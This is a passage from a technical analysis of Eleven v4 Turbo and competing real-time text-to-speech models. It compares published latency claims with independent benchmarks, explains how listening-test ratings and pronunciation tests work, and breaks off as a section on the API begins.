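The latency figures for TTS-2 changed quickly. At launch, Inworld promised a median time to first audio of under 200 ms for the speech stage alone. A later product page listed a P90, the value that 90% of requests stay below, of under 250 ms. By 9 August the release notes listed a P90 of 100 ms to the first byte. Both P90 figures start when the request reaches Inworld's servers and exclude the network. Inworld does not explain the improvement, which could come from faster serving software, a revised model or both. A steerable model had reached 100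 ms only about four months after ElevenLabs' guide ruled out v3 quality at Flash speed, though the latency figures don't show whether TTS-2 matched v3's quality.

On the same day, Inworld released TTS-2 Flash, with a P90 latency of 20 ms. It is cheaper than TTS-2 and five times as fast. It still accepts tags for sounds such as [laugh], but it does not follow directions about tone. Inworld's *Intro to Realtime TTS* recommends TTS-2 for the best quality and Flash for the lowest latency.

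| Model | Company's figure | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven v3 Conversational | about 165 ms | median, without network or application |
| Cartesia Sonic 3.5 | under 90 ms | the model alone, percentile not given |
| Inworld TTS-2, May 2026 | under 200 ms | median to first audio, speech stage alone |
| Inworld TTS-2, August 2026 | 100 ms | P90 to first byte, on the server |
| Inworld TTS-2 Flash | 20 ms | P90 to first byte, on the server |

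These figures cannot be used to rank the models, because they measure latency to different points and use different percentiles. A P90 of 100 ms, for example, is a stronger claim than a median of 100 ms. Coval, which runs a public benchmark of speech models, measures them all in the same way. Gradium, another vendor, published Coval's median times to first audio for 28 August 2026: 166 ms for Inworld TTS-2, 216 ms for Gradium's own model, 329 ms for Eleven v3 Conversational and 454 ms for Sonic 3.6, Cartesia's successor to Sonic 3.5. Gradium chose which competitors to include, and the numbers cover a single day.

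Sonic 3.5 had done much better in May, with a Coval median of about 188 ms according to *Lowest latency text-to-speech API* from Syftly, a comparison site that describes its figures as light estimates. Even that is more than twice the advertised 90 ms. Eleven v3 Conversational also took twice its published time. The companies' figures exclude network time, which explains some of the difference, but a builder comparing them in the summer of 2026 could easily have picked the slower model.

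## September 2026: Eleven v4 Turbo is released, and what its latency figures measure

ElevenLabs released Eleven v4 and Eleven v4 Turbo on 28 September 2026. Its founders, Staniszewski and Dabkowski, wrote that many customers had settled for a competent monotone, and they presented Turbo as a way to have an agent that is both fast and expressive.

Both models support more than 90 languages. According to the announcement, they follow audio tags more accurately than earlier models. They also accept freer instructions, such as [said angrily in French accent], and sound effects, such as [phone buzzing]. A voice recorded in one language can speak another with a native accent. Eleven v4 can clone a voice from a ten-second recording, according to Webrazzi's *ElevenLabs, 90'dan fazla dili destekleyen Eleven v4 ve v4 Turbo'yu tanıttı* (2026).

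The table compares the new models with the two that ElevenLabs already sold for live use. The latencies are ElevenLabs' own medians and exclude network and application time. The voice limits for the v4 models come from ElevenLabs' developer guide *Stream dialogue in real-time*.

| Model | Latency | Languages | Text limit (characters) | Voices | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven v4 | none listed | 90+ | 10,000 | up to 10 per connection | audiobooks, character voices, dialogue between speakers |
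| Eleven v4 Turbo | about 100 ms | 90+ | none listed | 1 per connection | support agents, assistants, interactive characters |
| Eleven v3 Conversational | about 165 ms | 70+ | none listed | none listed | expressive live dialogue |
| Eleven Flash v2.5 | about 100 ms | 32 | 40,000 | 1 per request | live speech at the lowest cost |

Ten thousand characters is about ten minutes of audio. A limit like that matters little for Turbo, because an agent sends it a sentence or two at a time over an open connection. The single voice restricts a game with several speaking roles, but not a dental practice's phone line.

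ElevenLabs' model list calls both Turbo and v3 Conversational its "most expressive" real-time model. The v3 entry probably predates Turbo's release, since ElevenLabs now recommends Turbo for real-time voice agents.

### What ElevenLabs has said about the design

Staniszewski and Dabkowski write that v4 has "an entirely new architecture" and that Turbo brings the same technology to live use. In the part of the announcement about the architecture, they write that the models can read the intended tone from the text, follow tags, and pronounce words spelled out in phonetic symbols, but they do not give the type of network, its size, the codec or the frame rate. The most specific technical statement is that ElevenLabs has a new method for capturing a speaker's identity, which should keep a voice consistent through a long call.

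How Turbo differs from v4 is also unclear. It could be a smaller network trained to imitate the larger one, a similar network with a codec that needs less computation, or one that sends a shorter first piece of audio. The formula for the time to first sound, *p* + *n* × *c* + *d*, therefore cannot be filled in for Turbo. The published medians show only that the total is about 65 ms lower than for v3 Conversational.

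The company's engineers also optimized Turbo and ElevenAgents together, "as one system". Any gain from that work should shorten the response delay of agents on the platform, but it would not appear in the 100 ms figure, which excludes the application's latency.

### Two medians for one model

The announcement reports a median inference latency of about 100 ms for Eleven v4 Turbo and a median "time to first speech" of about 150 ms. A chart compares the 150 ms with 262 to 814 ms for other models. The chart's image file is named "Latency-with-silence", so the 150 ms very probably includes any silence at the start of the audio, which would make it a time to first audio (TTFA).

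If both medians come from the same requests, the network and the silence together account for only about 50 ms. ElevenLabs puts the network round trip at 20 to 200 ms, so the test machine must have been fairly close to the company's servers, unless the test excluded network time. With a 20 ms round trip, the silence would last about 30 ms.

Builders elsewhere can expect longer delays. For Flash over a WebSocket, ElevenLabs lists a time to first byte of 100 to 150 ms in North America, Europe and South East Asia, and 150 to 200 ms in South Asia and North East Asia. If Turbo behaves like Flash, which has the same published inference latency, the first byte would take at least 150 ms to reach an agent hosted in Mumbai or Tokyo, and any silence at the start of the audio would add to the delay.

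Readers also can't tell from a median of 150 ms how long the test sentences were, whether the text arrived all at once, which voice the model used, or whether the connection was already open. These conditions can easily change the result by more than 50 ms. In tests that Gradium ran from Paris in March 2026, opening a new connection added 44 ms to its own model's median. ElevenLabs warned in an older latency guide that generating speech takes longer with professional voice clones, which it trains on longer recordings, than with its default voices.

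The type of connection can even change which model is fastest. In *Latency Is a Sum, Not a Number*, Minessale timed the speech models available on SignalWire, the voice platform he runs, first with a separate request for each sentence and then over a connection kept open. Smallest's model took 1,135 ms with separate requests and 322 ms over the open connection, whereas ElevenLabs' took 203 ms and 221 ms. He ran only three trials of each, enough to establish Smallest's difference of about 800 ms but not ElevenLabs' difference of 18 ms. A vendor could make the same rival look very slow or merely average by choosing the connection, even if every measurement were correct. The range of 262 to 814 ms in ElevenLabs' chart therefore means little without the test conditions.

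### Why silence at the start counts

A speech model can send its first data quickly, but that data may not contain any speech. The first bytes may be a file header, which contains no audio, and the first audio may be silence, which plays in real time, so the caller has to wait through it.

*Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, therefore adds any opening silence to the TTFA. In its example, the first piece of audio arrives after 100 ms and opens with 250 ms of silence, so the TTFA is 350 ms. A benchmark that stopped timing when the first piece arrived would report 100 ms.

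Artificial Analysis finds where the sound begins by cutting the audio into 10 ms windows and taking the first whose average loudness exceeds −40 decibels relative to full scale. Coval uses a threshold of 0.01 on a normalized signal. If full volume is 1 on that scale, the two thresholds are the same, because 20 × log₁₀(0.01) = −40.

Coval and Gradium's *How a benchmark change produced a faster TTS model* (2026) explains that many models produce the sound of a breath before the first word. Listeners take the breath as the start of the reply, but software trained to detect speech often doesn't classify it as speech. Coval chose a loudness threshold so that the breath would count. With expressive models, an opening sigh or laugh can also end the latency measurement before the first word. That seems right for a caller, who can hear that the agent has started, but it means that "time to first speech"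 may not be the time to the first word.

Silence at the start of the audio can change which service a caller hears first. In Minessale's tests with separate requests, Microsoft's Azure returned its first byte after 107 ms, faster than any other service, but its audio began with 240 ms of silence. ElevenLabs took 183 ms to return its first byte but had only 20 ms of silence. A caller would have heard Azure after 347 ms and ElevenLabs after 203 ms. With the connection already open, ElevenLabs returned its first byte after 131 ms, but the silence grew to 90 ms, so the caller would have heard speech no sooner, after 221 ms.

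Minessale tested an unnamed ElevenLabs model that predates Turbo. That model's 90 ms of silence is longer than the 50 ms between Turbo's two medians. If those medians are comparable, Turbo starts its audio with much less silence than the older model did over an open connection.

On 3 June 2026, Coval began counting the silence at the start of the audio as part of latency. That day the median latency for Gradium's model rose from 171.9 ms to 429.6 ms, although Gradium had changed neither the model nor its servers. The model's audio started with a median of 225 ms of silence, and sometimes as much as 655 ms. Gradium then trained a replacement that starts with audible sound. The new model takes 214 ms to send its first audio, which is longer than the old model took, but a listener hears it about 170 ms sooner.

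Silence made up 28% of the wait across Coval's benchmark in September. Cartesia's Sonic 3.5 had one of the fastest round trips, at 151 ms, followed by 134 ms of silence. Its May median of about 188 ms left out the silence, so most of the apparent slowdown since then comes from the new definition, which includes it.

### Independent timings

Artificial Analysis measures Eleven v4 Turbo and its competitors. Once a day, at a random time, it picks a random English voice, sends one warm-up request that does not count, and then times twelve prompts. Three prompts fall in each of four length bands, from 20–45 characters to 450–700. All models receive the same prompts in the same order.

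Artificial Analysis' *Best Provider Voice Text to Speech (TTS) Models* first lists average latency over seven days, which a few very slow requests can pull well above the median. A builder checking ElevenLabs' 150 ms figure should instead use the page's variance chart, which shows the median, the middle half of requests, and the 10th and 90th percentiles. In one week after the launch, the page had four days of measurements for Turbo and three other ElevenLabs models, and seven days for 21 other models. At twelve prompts a day, that is 48 requests for each of the four ElevenLabs models and 84 for each of the other 21. Forty-eight requests are enough for a reasonable median but too few to measure the slowest 5% reliably, since that would be only two or three requests.

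The test also gives each model its complete text from the start, unlike a live call, and it would not detect stalls later in the speech.

Coval's results for 8 September, shortly before Turbo came out, show the latency of Turbo's competitors. Coval had timed each model 480 times over the previous day, and Gradium published the results from Coval's live page. All the figures include network time and the silence at the start of the audio.

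| Model | Median TTFA (ms) | P95 (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Fluxions vui | 51 | 96 |
| Inworld TTS-2 Flash | 75 | 111 |
| Palabra TTS v1 | 103 | 144 |
| Inworld TTS-2 | 170 | 230 |
| ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 | 185 | 225 |
| Gradium TTS | 214 | 346 |
| Soniox TTS Rt v2 | 255 | 311 |
| Cartesia Sonic 3.5 | 269 | 346 |
| Eleven v3 Conversational | 320 | 393 |
| Cartesia Sonic 3.6 | 440 | 696 |

Gradium sells one of these models and chose which rows to publish, but Coval made the measurements, and Gradium's model ranks only sixth here.

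Coval's results for the two earlier ElevenLabs models allow a rough forecast for Turbo. Its median for Flash v2.5 is 85 ms above the published 100 ms, and its median for v3 Conversational is 155 ms above the published 165 ms. Adding the same margins to Turbo's 100 ms gives 185 to 255 ms, more than the 150 ms in the announcement. The forecast would be too high if Turbo's audio starts with less silence than its predecessors' audio. ElevenLabs may well have worked on reducing that silence once benchmarks started to count it.

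Both ElevenLabs models had consistent latency, with P95 values about 22% above their medians, compared with 58% for Cartesia's Sonic 3.6. If Turbo has the same spread as the ElevenLabs models and its median really is 150 ms, 95% of its replies should start within about 185 ms. If its median is 255 ms, the P95 would be around 310 ms.

### Flash goes from 75 ms to 100 ms

In the spring of 2026, ElevenLabs listed an inference latency of about 75 ms for its Flash models. It now lists about 100 ms for Flash v2.5, which matches Turbo's figure, and about 135 ms for the English-only Flash v2. Under the earlier figure, Turbo's latency would be a third higher than Flash v2.5's.

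The figure most likely rose because ElevenLabs changed what it measures. The older figure applied to "typical short inputs" under normal load, and according to the guide, longer texts, busy servers and complex voices would all raise it. If the company now takes the median of a wider range of requests, the figure would rise even if the model had stayed the same. The separate number for Flash v2 also suggests a change in measurement, since ElevenLabs had previously quoted one latency for the whole family.

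Flash could also have become slower, for instance if ElevenLabs moved some of its hardware to newer models. Outside measurements don't show whether this happened, because Vapi's median of 197 ms in June and Coval's 185 ms in September came from different machines, and only Coval counted the opening silence. Both figures are far above 75 ms, but they include network latency.

ElevenLabs had predicted that no model would combine v3's quality with Flash's speed, but its documentation now lists Turbo, a highly expressive model, at the same latency as Flash. If listeners find that Turbo sounds as good as v3, the prediction failed within months. However, the two latencies match partly because ElevenLabs revised Flash's figure upwards. Turbo is still about 25 ms slower than Flash's original figure of 75 ms, though hardly any caller would notice the difference.

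### Is it the fastest?

Turbo is the fastest model in ElevenLabs' chart, but not the fastest on the market. Three models in Coval's September results had medians of 103 ms or less, including silence. If any of them were in the chart, ElevenLabs must have measured a latency at least two and a half times Coval's figure. More likely, the company left them out of the comparison. The slowest model in the chart took 814 ms, almost twice the highest median on Coval's board that day, 440 ms.

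Turbo also does not lead on inference time alone. It ties with Flash v2.5, and Inworld's P90 of 20 ms for TTS-2 Flash is a fifth of Turbo's median.

A claim about Turbo's speed is easier to defend if it covers only models that take directions about tone, because a buyer who needs a voice that can sound concerned would rule out TTS-2 Flash. Among these models, Inworld TTS-2 had a Coval median of 170 ms, 20 ms more than ElevenLabs' figure for Turbo, but differences between test set-ups are often larger than that. The forecast of 185 to 255 ms for Turbo would make it slower than TTS-2. ElevenLabs can reasonably call Turbo one of the fastest expressive models, but the evidence does not yet show that it is the fastest.

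A first-place latency ranking may not last long. In July 2026 the speech company Palabra announced, in a statement published by CIO Dive (2026), that it ranked first on Coval's benchmark at 104 ms, with its closest competitor about twice as slow. By 8 September its median was 103 ms and two models were ahead of it.

### Waiting for the first eight words

None of these figures includes the time that Turbo's server spends waiting for text. According to ElevenLabs, the server collects about 40 characters and 8 words before it generates the first audio, so that the model has enough context. English text averages roughly 0.75 words per token, so eight words take about 10.7 tokens. At *r* tokens per second, the wait is

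8 / (0.75 × *r*) seconds

This comes to about 130 ms for a language model that writes 80 tokens per second and 270 ms for one that writes 40, measured from about the first token. Eight ordinary English words, with their spaces, come to roughly 40 characters, so the server usually reaches both thresholds at about the same time.

If Turbo then needs 150 ms to produce audible speech, the caller hears it about 280 ms after the language model starts generating text at the faster speed, or 420 ms at the slower one. The language model's speed therefore changes the delay by about 140 ms, more than twice the 65 ms difference between Turbo and v3 Conversational.

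Twilio's latency budget includes the language model's time only up to its first token and allows 100 ms for speech. Replacing that 100 ms with the time to fill the text buffer plus Turbo's 150 ms raises the total from 1,115 ms to about 1,295 ms at 80 tokens per second, and to about 1,435 ms at 40, which is above Twilio's upper limit of 1,400 ms. Both totals are slightly too high if the 150 ms includes network time that the budget already counts. Other speech models also need some text before they start, so the buffering delay is not unique to Turbo.

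The reply "Thursday at ten is free." has 24 characters and five words, which is below both thresholds, so the server keeps waiting if the application sends nothing more. Because many answers on the phone are this short, the application should end every reply with a flush command, which tells the server to generate audio from whatever text it has.

A builder could also flush earlier, for example after an opening "Of course." The caller would hear those two words sooner, and they would cover part of the wait for the rest of the reply. But the model would have to choose a tone for them without knowing whether good or bad news follows. An "Of course" before "but we're fully booked" should not sound cheerful. Experiments with VoXtream2 found that a model needs only a few upcoming phonemes to pronounce words intelligibly, but the right emotion can depend on the whole sentence. ElevenLabs' requirement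 of eight words is probably a compromise between starting early and having enough text to choose the right emotion.

Flash's WebSocket lets the developer set how many characters the server collects before generating each piece of audio, whereas Turbo's threshold is fixed. In ElevenLabs' example of a setting that can cause delays, the server waits for 125 characters, which a language model would take about 0.4 seconds to produce at 80 tokens per second. A badly configured Flash agent can therefore start speaking later than one that uses Turbo's default, even though the two models have the same inference latency. Flash also has an automatic mode that manages the threshold for the developer.

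Waiting for eight words is usually quicker than waiting for a full sentence. In Agora's two recorded turns, a full sentence took 212 ms and 642 ms from the first token.

### What the caller gains

Moving from v3 Conversational to Turbo cuts the published median latency from 165 ms to 100 ms. That would shorten an agent's response delay of 1.1 seconds to 1.035 seconds, a reduction of 6%. The same 65 ms is almost 10% of ElevenLabs' own 680 ms budget, but only 1% to 4% of the median delays in the systems that Meyer and colleagues tested, which ran from 1.62 to 5.28 seconds.

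The audible saving could be larger. Coval measured 320 ms for v3 Conversational, so if Turbo achieved 150 ms under the same conditions, the caller would hear the reply 170 ms sooner, a reduction of about 15%. At the forecast 185 to 255 ms, the saving would be 65 to 135 ms.

Changes elsewhere in the agent can save more time than Turbo does. Minessale reports response times for two SignalWire configurations with the same language model and ElevenLabs voice. The first waited for up to 1,000 ms of silence before treating the caller's turn as finished, and took an average of 1.46 seconds to respond. The second waited for up to 250 ms and took an average of 1.10 seconds. The 360 ms difference is more than five times the published gain from Turbo, but the shorter wait may not account for all of it because the faster configuration also had a lower sampling temperature.

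The choice of language model matters even more. In the same article, GPT-4.1 nano took 459 ms to write its first speakable phrase, and GPT-4.1 mini took 1,198 ms. Minessale's company sells a platform that competes partly on turn detection, so it has a reason to stress delays outside the speech model, but differences this large leave little doubt that those delays matter.

Staniszewski and Dabkowski use the inference latency of about 100 ms when they write that Turbo can be faster than the average pause between two people. The 150 ms to the first audible speech would also be under the 208 ms average, but both figures are above the later average of 59 ms.

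The comparison also leaves out the time it takes to write the reply. Including the wait for eight words, Turbo's first sound comes at least 280 ms after a language model starts writing at 80 tokens per second. That is longer than the 208 ms pause, even if speech recognition and turn detection take no time. Minessale estimates that a phone call adds another 120 to 200 ms to carry the audio in both directions. Two people talking by phone face a similar delay, however.

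The claim is far off for the agent as a whole. With a response delay of 1.1 seconds, the caller would still wait about a second even if Turbo produced its first sound instantly.

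## How Eleven v4 Turbo sounds: listening tests and pronunciation tests

ElevenLabs made its main claims about sound quality for Eleven v4, not for Turbo. Staniszewski and Dabkowski write that Artificial Analysis ranked v4 first, and that v4 won between 65% and 81% of blind comparisons with competing models, or about 75% overall. They say that Turbo is fast and uses the same underlying technology, but builders can't judge from this how Turbo sounds.

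Two outside organisations, Artificial Analysis and Vapi, have run listening tests on Turbo. Their results suggest that Turbo sounds about as good as v4, but the results differ sharply on how good v4 is.

### How the arena turns votes into ratings

In the Speech Arena run by Artificial Analysis, a listener plays two clips of the same text, spoken by two unnamed models, and picks the better one. The listener must play a minimum portion of each clip before voting and cannot choose a tie. The texts cover customer service, assistants, knowledge sharing and entertainment, and some contain strings of letters and digits. Artificial Analysis equalizes the loudness of the clips so that volume does not affect the vote. Most votes behind the published ratings come from a paid panel. For English, the panel members are native speakers living in the US or UK.

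Artificial Analysis then fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes. This gives each speech model a single number, its Elo rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model beats the other:

share of votes won by A = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A) / 400))

The fitting procedure finds the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. Two models that were never paired in a vote can therefore be compared through the models that both were paired with. Only the differences between ratings matter, so Artificial Analysis fixes one model's rating at 1,000 and measures the rest relative to it.

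If model A is 30 points ahead of another model, it should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.075)) = 54% of the votes. A lead of 100 points gives 64%. Voters compare the voices side by side, so a caller who hears only one voice may not notice a 30-point difference.

Artificial Analysis keeps two leaderboards. On the provider-voice leaderboard, each model speaks with up to eight of its own company's voices, male and female, American and British. This is close to what a customer gets off the shelf, but a company can gain points by offering a pleasant voice. On the controlled-voice leaderboard, every model clones the same recorded voices, eight for English. This removes the advantage of a good stock voice but makes the result depend on how well each model clones. All the Artificial Analysis Elo ratings in the next two parts come from the provider-voice leaderboard.

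### The board before and after the launch

Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* ranked 92 models in early August 2026, eight weeks before v4 came out.

| Rank | Model | Elo | 95% interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speechify Simba 3.2 | 1,229 | ±16 | 1,632 |
| 5 | Cartesia Sonic 3.5 | 1,202 | ±14 | 2,457 |
| 9 | Inworld TTS-2 | 1,189 | ±14 | 2,190 |
| 10 | Eleven v3 | 1,173 | ±12 | 3,920 |
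| 28 | ElevenLabs Turbo v2.5 | 1,098 | ±11 | 7,020 |
| 35 | ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 | 1,081 | ±11 | 5,697 |

Eleven v3 was 92 points ahead of Flash v2.5, so listeners would prefer it in about 63% of comparisons. ElevenLabs' customers gave up roughly this much quality to get the fastest voice. But later in August, Artificial Analysis' *v3 Conversational Quality Elo, Speed & Price Analysis* gave v3 Conversational a rating of 1,220, higher than v3's. On this leaderboard, ElevenLabs had matched v3's quality at close to Flash's speed even before v4 Turbo.

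Small leads at the top mean very little. Simba 3.2 was two points ahead of Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus, which corresponds to winning 50.3% of votes between the two. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen Audio 3.0 TTS Plus tops the competition* lists the same models in the opposite order, again two points apart. With intervals of ±16, the order of two models is reasonably certain only if they are more than about 20 points apart.

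The lead changed hands several times that autumn.

| Date in 2026 | Leader | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Early August | Simba 3.2 | 1,229 |
| 8 September | Cartesia Sonic 3.6 | 1,282 |
| After the launch on 28 September | Eleven v4 | 1,341 |
| 29 November | Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS-Plus | 1,349 |

The September figure comes from Gradium (2026), which had no reason to flatter Cartesia, a competitor. The two later figures are from Artificial Analysis.

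Eleven v4's rating was 168 points above v3's August rating, enough to win 72% of votes, which is a big improvement for one generation. It led Sonic 3.6 by 59 points, enough to win 58% of votes. If v4 kept its rating until late November, Qwen's eight-point lead would give it 51% of votes, effectively a tie. On 2 December the speech company Fish Audio announced that its new S3 Pro was also tied for first place (Cao (2026), in *Fish Audio S3 Pro*). So ElevenLabs' claim to first place was true when the company made it, and two months later v4 was one of several models near the top.

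Other models ranked first on other leaderboards. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Google launches two benchmark-topping speech generation models* that, five days before ElevenLabs' launch, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS took first place on a benchmark from the startup Hume AI.

ElevenLabs' own preference test is broadly in line with these ratings. Eleven v4 won 65% to 81% of comparisons, which corresponds to a lead of 108 to 252 points. It was 112 points above Simba 3.2's August rating and 260 above Flash v2.5's, so the company's range is about what one would expect against opponents between those two levels. The range would be too high for Sonic 3.6, against which the arena ratings predict a win rate of only 58%. ElevenLabs' chart has the file name "Expressiveness-chart", so the company may have chosen emotional texts, which would favour v4.

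### How far Turbo is behind v4

While v4 led the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis also listed v4 Turbo among the models with the best combination of quality and price. Such a listing requires a quality rating, so listeners had evidently voted on Turbo by then. The summary gives a number only for v4, but the listing narrows down where Turbo ranked.

A model qualifies if few others are both cheaper and better. ElevenLabs charged $50 per million characters for Flash v2.5, its low-cost live model, and Turbo presumably costs at least as much. Cartesia charged $49 for Sonic 3.5. If Sonic 3.6 also cost $49 and was still rated about 1,282, Turbo probably scored at least that. That would put it at most 59 points behind v4, and listeners would choose v4 in at most 58% of comparisons. This is only an estimate, because a model can qualify even if a few others are both cheaper and better.

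Pairs of models from the same company show what speed has usually cost. The ratings are from August.

| Slower model | Faster model | Lead of the slower model | Its expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inworld TTS-1.5 Max | TTS-1.5 Mini | 64 | 59% |
| MiniMax Speech 2.8 HD | Speech 2.8 Turbo | 26 | 54% |
| MiniMax Speech 2.6 HD | Speech 2.6 Turbo | 10 | 51% |
| ElevenLabs Multilingual v2 | Turbo v2.5 | −1 | 50% |
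| Eleven v3 | v3 Conversational | −47 | 43% |

The faster model never scored much lower, and in the last pair it scored higher. ElevenLabs tuned v3 Conversational for dialogue, and two of the arena's four kinds of text are customer service and assistants, where a theatrical reading can easily count against a model. Turbo could benefit in the same way. It would not be surprising if v4 and Turbo scored around 30 points apart or the same.

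### The Humanness Index puts both v4 models in the middle

Vapi's listening test includes both v4 models and gives a much less favorable result. According to Vapi's *The Humanness Index*, Vapi clones one conversational voice onto every model, plays listeners two versions of the same customer-support line, and asks which sounds more human. Vapi also includes recordings of a real person in the comparisons and uses their rating to define a score of 100. It normalizes the loudness of all clips, human and synthetic, and converts them to MP3. Vapi has collected about 14,000 votes on 25 models.

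Vapi's *ElevenLabs Flash v2* gives the standings for 12 November 2026.

| Rank | Model | Humanness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eleven v3 | 98 |
| 10 | ElevenLabs Turbo v2 | 77 |
| 11 | ElevenLabs Flash v2 | 76 |
| 12 | Cartesia Sonic 3.6 | 71 |
| 13 | Eleven v4 | 71 |
| 14 | Eleven v4 Turbo | 71 |
| 19 | ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 | 69 |

This is the most direct comparison of the two v4 models, and it shows no difference between them. Both are far below v3, and even below Turbo v2, which dates from 2023.

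The scores have wide margins of error. Flash v2 had 1,069 votes, and Vapi put its likely rank anywhere from 9 to 14. New models start with far fewer votes, and Vapi reported that the two newest had barely 120 each at one point. With 120 votes, the margin of error on a model's share of wins is about 9 percentage points either way, or roughly 20 points of humanness. With 1,069 votes, it is about 3 percentage points, or 7 points of humanness. The v4 models had been on sale for only six weeks by 12 November. Even with a thousand votes each, the test could easily miss a 30-point Elo gap between them.

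Vapi also publishes the ratings behind its leading models' humanness scores, and one point of humanness equals about 3.2 rating points. If those ratings use the usual Elo scale, the two leaderboards can be compared directly. The table shows the share of votes that the first model in each pair should win.

| Pair | Artificial Analysis | Vapi |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven v3 against Flash v2.5 | 63% | 63% |
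| Eleven v4 against Flash v2.5 | 82% | 51% |
| Eleven v4 against Eleven v3 | 72% | 38% |

The boards agree about the two older models and contradict each other about v4. Too few votes could explain some of this, but probably not all of it. Cloning could also be a cause. Vapi uses a single source voice, so a model that reproduces that voice badly is at a disadvantage in every comparison. Poor cloning would be surprising, since ElevenLabs advertises better cloning in v4, but one voice is a limited test. Speaking style may also matter. A model built to be emotive can sound overdone when it reads out the status of a parcel, and Vapi asks listeners which voice is more human, not which is more pleasant or impressive.

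Sonic 3.6 shows a similar pattern, leading the Artificial Analysis board in early September but scoring 71 with Vapi. Simba 3.2 did well on both. Artificial Analysis's controlled-voice board could help separate the explanations. A high rating for v4 there would make it less likely that the cause is poor cloning in general, and more likely that it is Vapi's particular voice, its support lines or its phone-quality audio.

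Vapi shows the scores inside its own agent platform, but says a model's availability there doesn't affect its score. Its test is also closer to a support call than the arena is. The result is therefore important for builders who plan to clone a company's voice for a phone line, and a good reason to compare v4 Turbo with v3 Conversational and Flash on that voice before switching.

### What a phone line takes away

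A traditional phone line carries frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 Hz. A recording with 24,000 samples per second can hold frequencies up to 12,000 Hz, so the line discards most of that range. Breathiness, crispness and the hiss of an "s" suffer most because they depend heavily on high frequencies. Rhythm, pauses and emphasis survive, and so does intonation, because listeners can work out a voice's pitch from the remaining harmonics.

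ElevenLabs claims that the v4 models have cleaner audio and more natural delivery. Callers on an ordinary phone line would hear most of the improvement in delivery but miss much of the improvement in audio quality. Users of an app that carries the full range of frequencies would hear both.

Phone audio could explain some of v4's weak result with Vapi, whose clips are at phone quality, but it is unlikely to be the main reason. If the narrow frequency band hid most differences between models, the gap between v3 and Flash v2.5 should also be smaller on Vapi's board, but it is the same on both boards. This comparison is not clean, because the boards also differ in voices and texts, and the effects of these differences might cancel out. A better test would play the same clips to the same listeners both at full quality and through a phone codec.

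### Names, numbers and codes

A voice agent that misreads a booking reference is of little use, even if it sounds pleasant. In *EmergentTTS-Eval*, Manku, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that many speech tests use text too easy to reveal such errors, and they propose harder material, including web addresses, formulas and foreign words.

Artificial Analysis tests pronunciation separately from preference. Every model reads the same English sentences in one American voice, and each sentence contains at least one difficult passage. The passages fall into four groups:

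- words whose pronunciation depends on context, such as "wound"
- shorthand that the model has to expand, such as 6'2" or Chapter XVII
- exact sequences, such as an email address or a file name
- names of brands and places, and other terms such as "façade"

At least three reviewers judge nearly every clip without knowing which model produced it. They are asked whether the model pronounced the passage naturally and correctly, and answer "yes", "no" or "I could not tell". The score is the share of "yes" answers, leaving out "I could not tell". Artificial Analysis sends the text as written and leaves each model's normalization setting at its default.

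Cao reports these results for four models, two of which her own company sells.

| Model | Passages pronounced correctly |
|---|---|
| Fish Audio S3 Pro | 95.8% |
| Eleven v4 | 91.7% |
| Fish Audio S2.1 Pro | 88.1% |
| Cartesia Sonic 3.6 | 74.4% |

Eleven v4 made about twice as many errors as S3 Pro, but a third as many as Sonic 3.6. Sonic 3.6 had led the preference board in September, so listeners can evidently like a voice that often misreads difficult text. If a call contained five passages this hard and errors were independent, v4 would get at least one wrong in 35% of calls, S3 Pro in 19% and Sonic 3.6 in 77%. Most calls have fewer such passages, but calls to a pharmacy or parcel service could easily have five.

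These results are for v4 and do not transfer to Turbo. A faster model may use a smaller network or simpler text processing, as Flash v2.5 does when it skips normalization. The most similar model with a published score is v3 Conversational, ElevenLabs' previous live model. It had a 65.4% pass rate on difficult text in Gradium's August 2026 test, compared with 75.1% for Sonic 3.6 and 81.0% for Gradium's own model. Sonic scored a similar 74.4% in Artificial Analysis's test, which suggests that the two tests are about equally hard. If so, v4 is far better at difficult text than v3 Conversational, and Turbo could fall anywhere between them. Builders should test Turbo on real order numbers and addresses.

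Automatic tests are cheaper but worse at telling models apart. Cekura's benchmark for voice agents runs each clip through speech recognizers and checks whether they transcribe the difficult part correctly. Four models, including S3 Pro, tie at 100%, so the test can no longer separate the best ones. A recognizer may also use context to produce the right word even when the clip contains a mistake that a person would notice.

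tts-bench, an open-source comparison, has a separate board for 26 paid services, with clips of the same prompts alongside scores, prices and the time to first speech. Its developers treat human votes as the ground truth and automatic scores as a backstop. For a builder, the clips are probably the most useful part, because they allow a direct comparison on identical text.

### From single clips to whole calls

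The arena and the Humanness Index both test single clips, but a voice agent has to speak for many turns. Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026) warns that voice models can come to sound like different people as they go on. ElevenLabs says the v4 models avoid this, but listeners cannot judge that from a single clip.

Artificial Analysis also generates each clip only once and reuses it for every vote. This makes the votes consistent but gives little information about how often a model produces a bad take, which matters on a live call.

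Live text is also harder because Turbo normally starts speaking after about eight words. If a test supplies the whole text at once, as the arena probably does, Turbo can plan its tone better than it could during a call. Votes on naturalness also don't measure whether a model follows directions. A voice that skips the [sighs] tag but reads the line pleasantly could still win, even though audio tags are one of the main reasons to choose Turbo over Flash.

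In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) ran a test closer to real use, in which paid participants held whole conversations with agents and chose between them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview led with a score of 1,046. ElevenLabs' default agent, which used GPT-4o mini as the language model and Eleven v3 as the voice, scored 937, even though Vapi's listeners rated Eleven v3 almost as human as a real person. At those scores, Google's agent would win about 65% of comparisons with ElevenLabs'. The agents people preferred tended to answer quickly, sound natural and produce few audio glitches.

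## Using Eleven v4 Turbo through the API

Developers who build their own cascade connect Eleven v4 Turbo to it through the Text to Dialogue WebSocket, which ElevenLabs introduced with v3 Conversational. The application opens a connection when the call starts and uses it to send text and receive audio until the caller hangs up.

### One session, message by message

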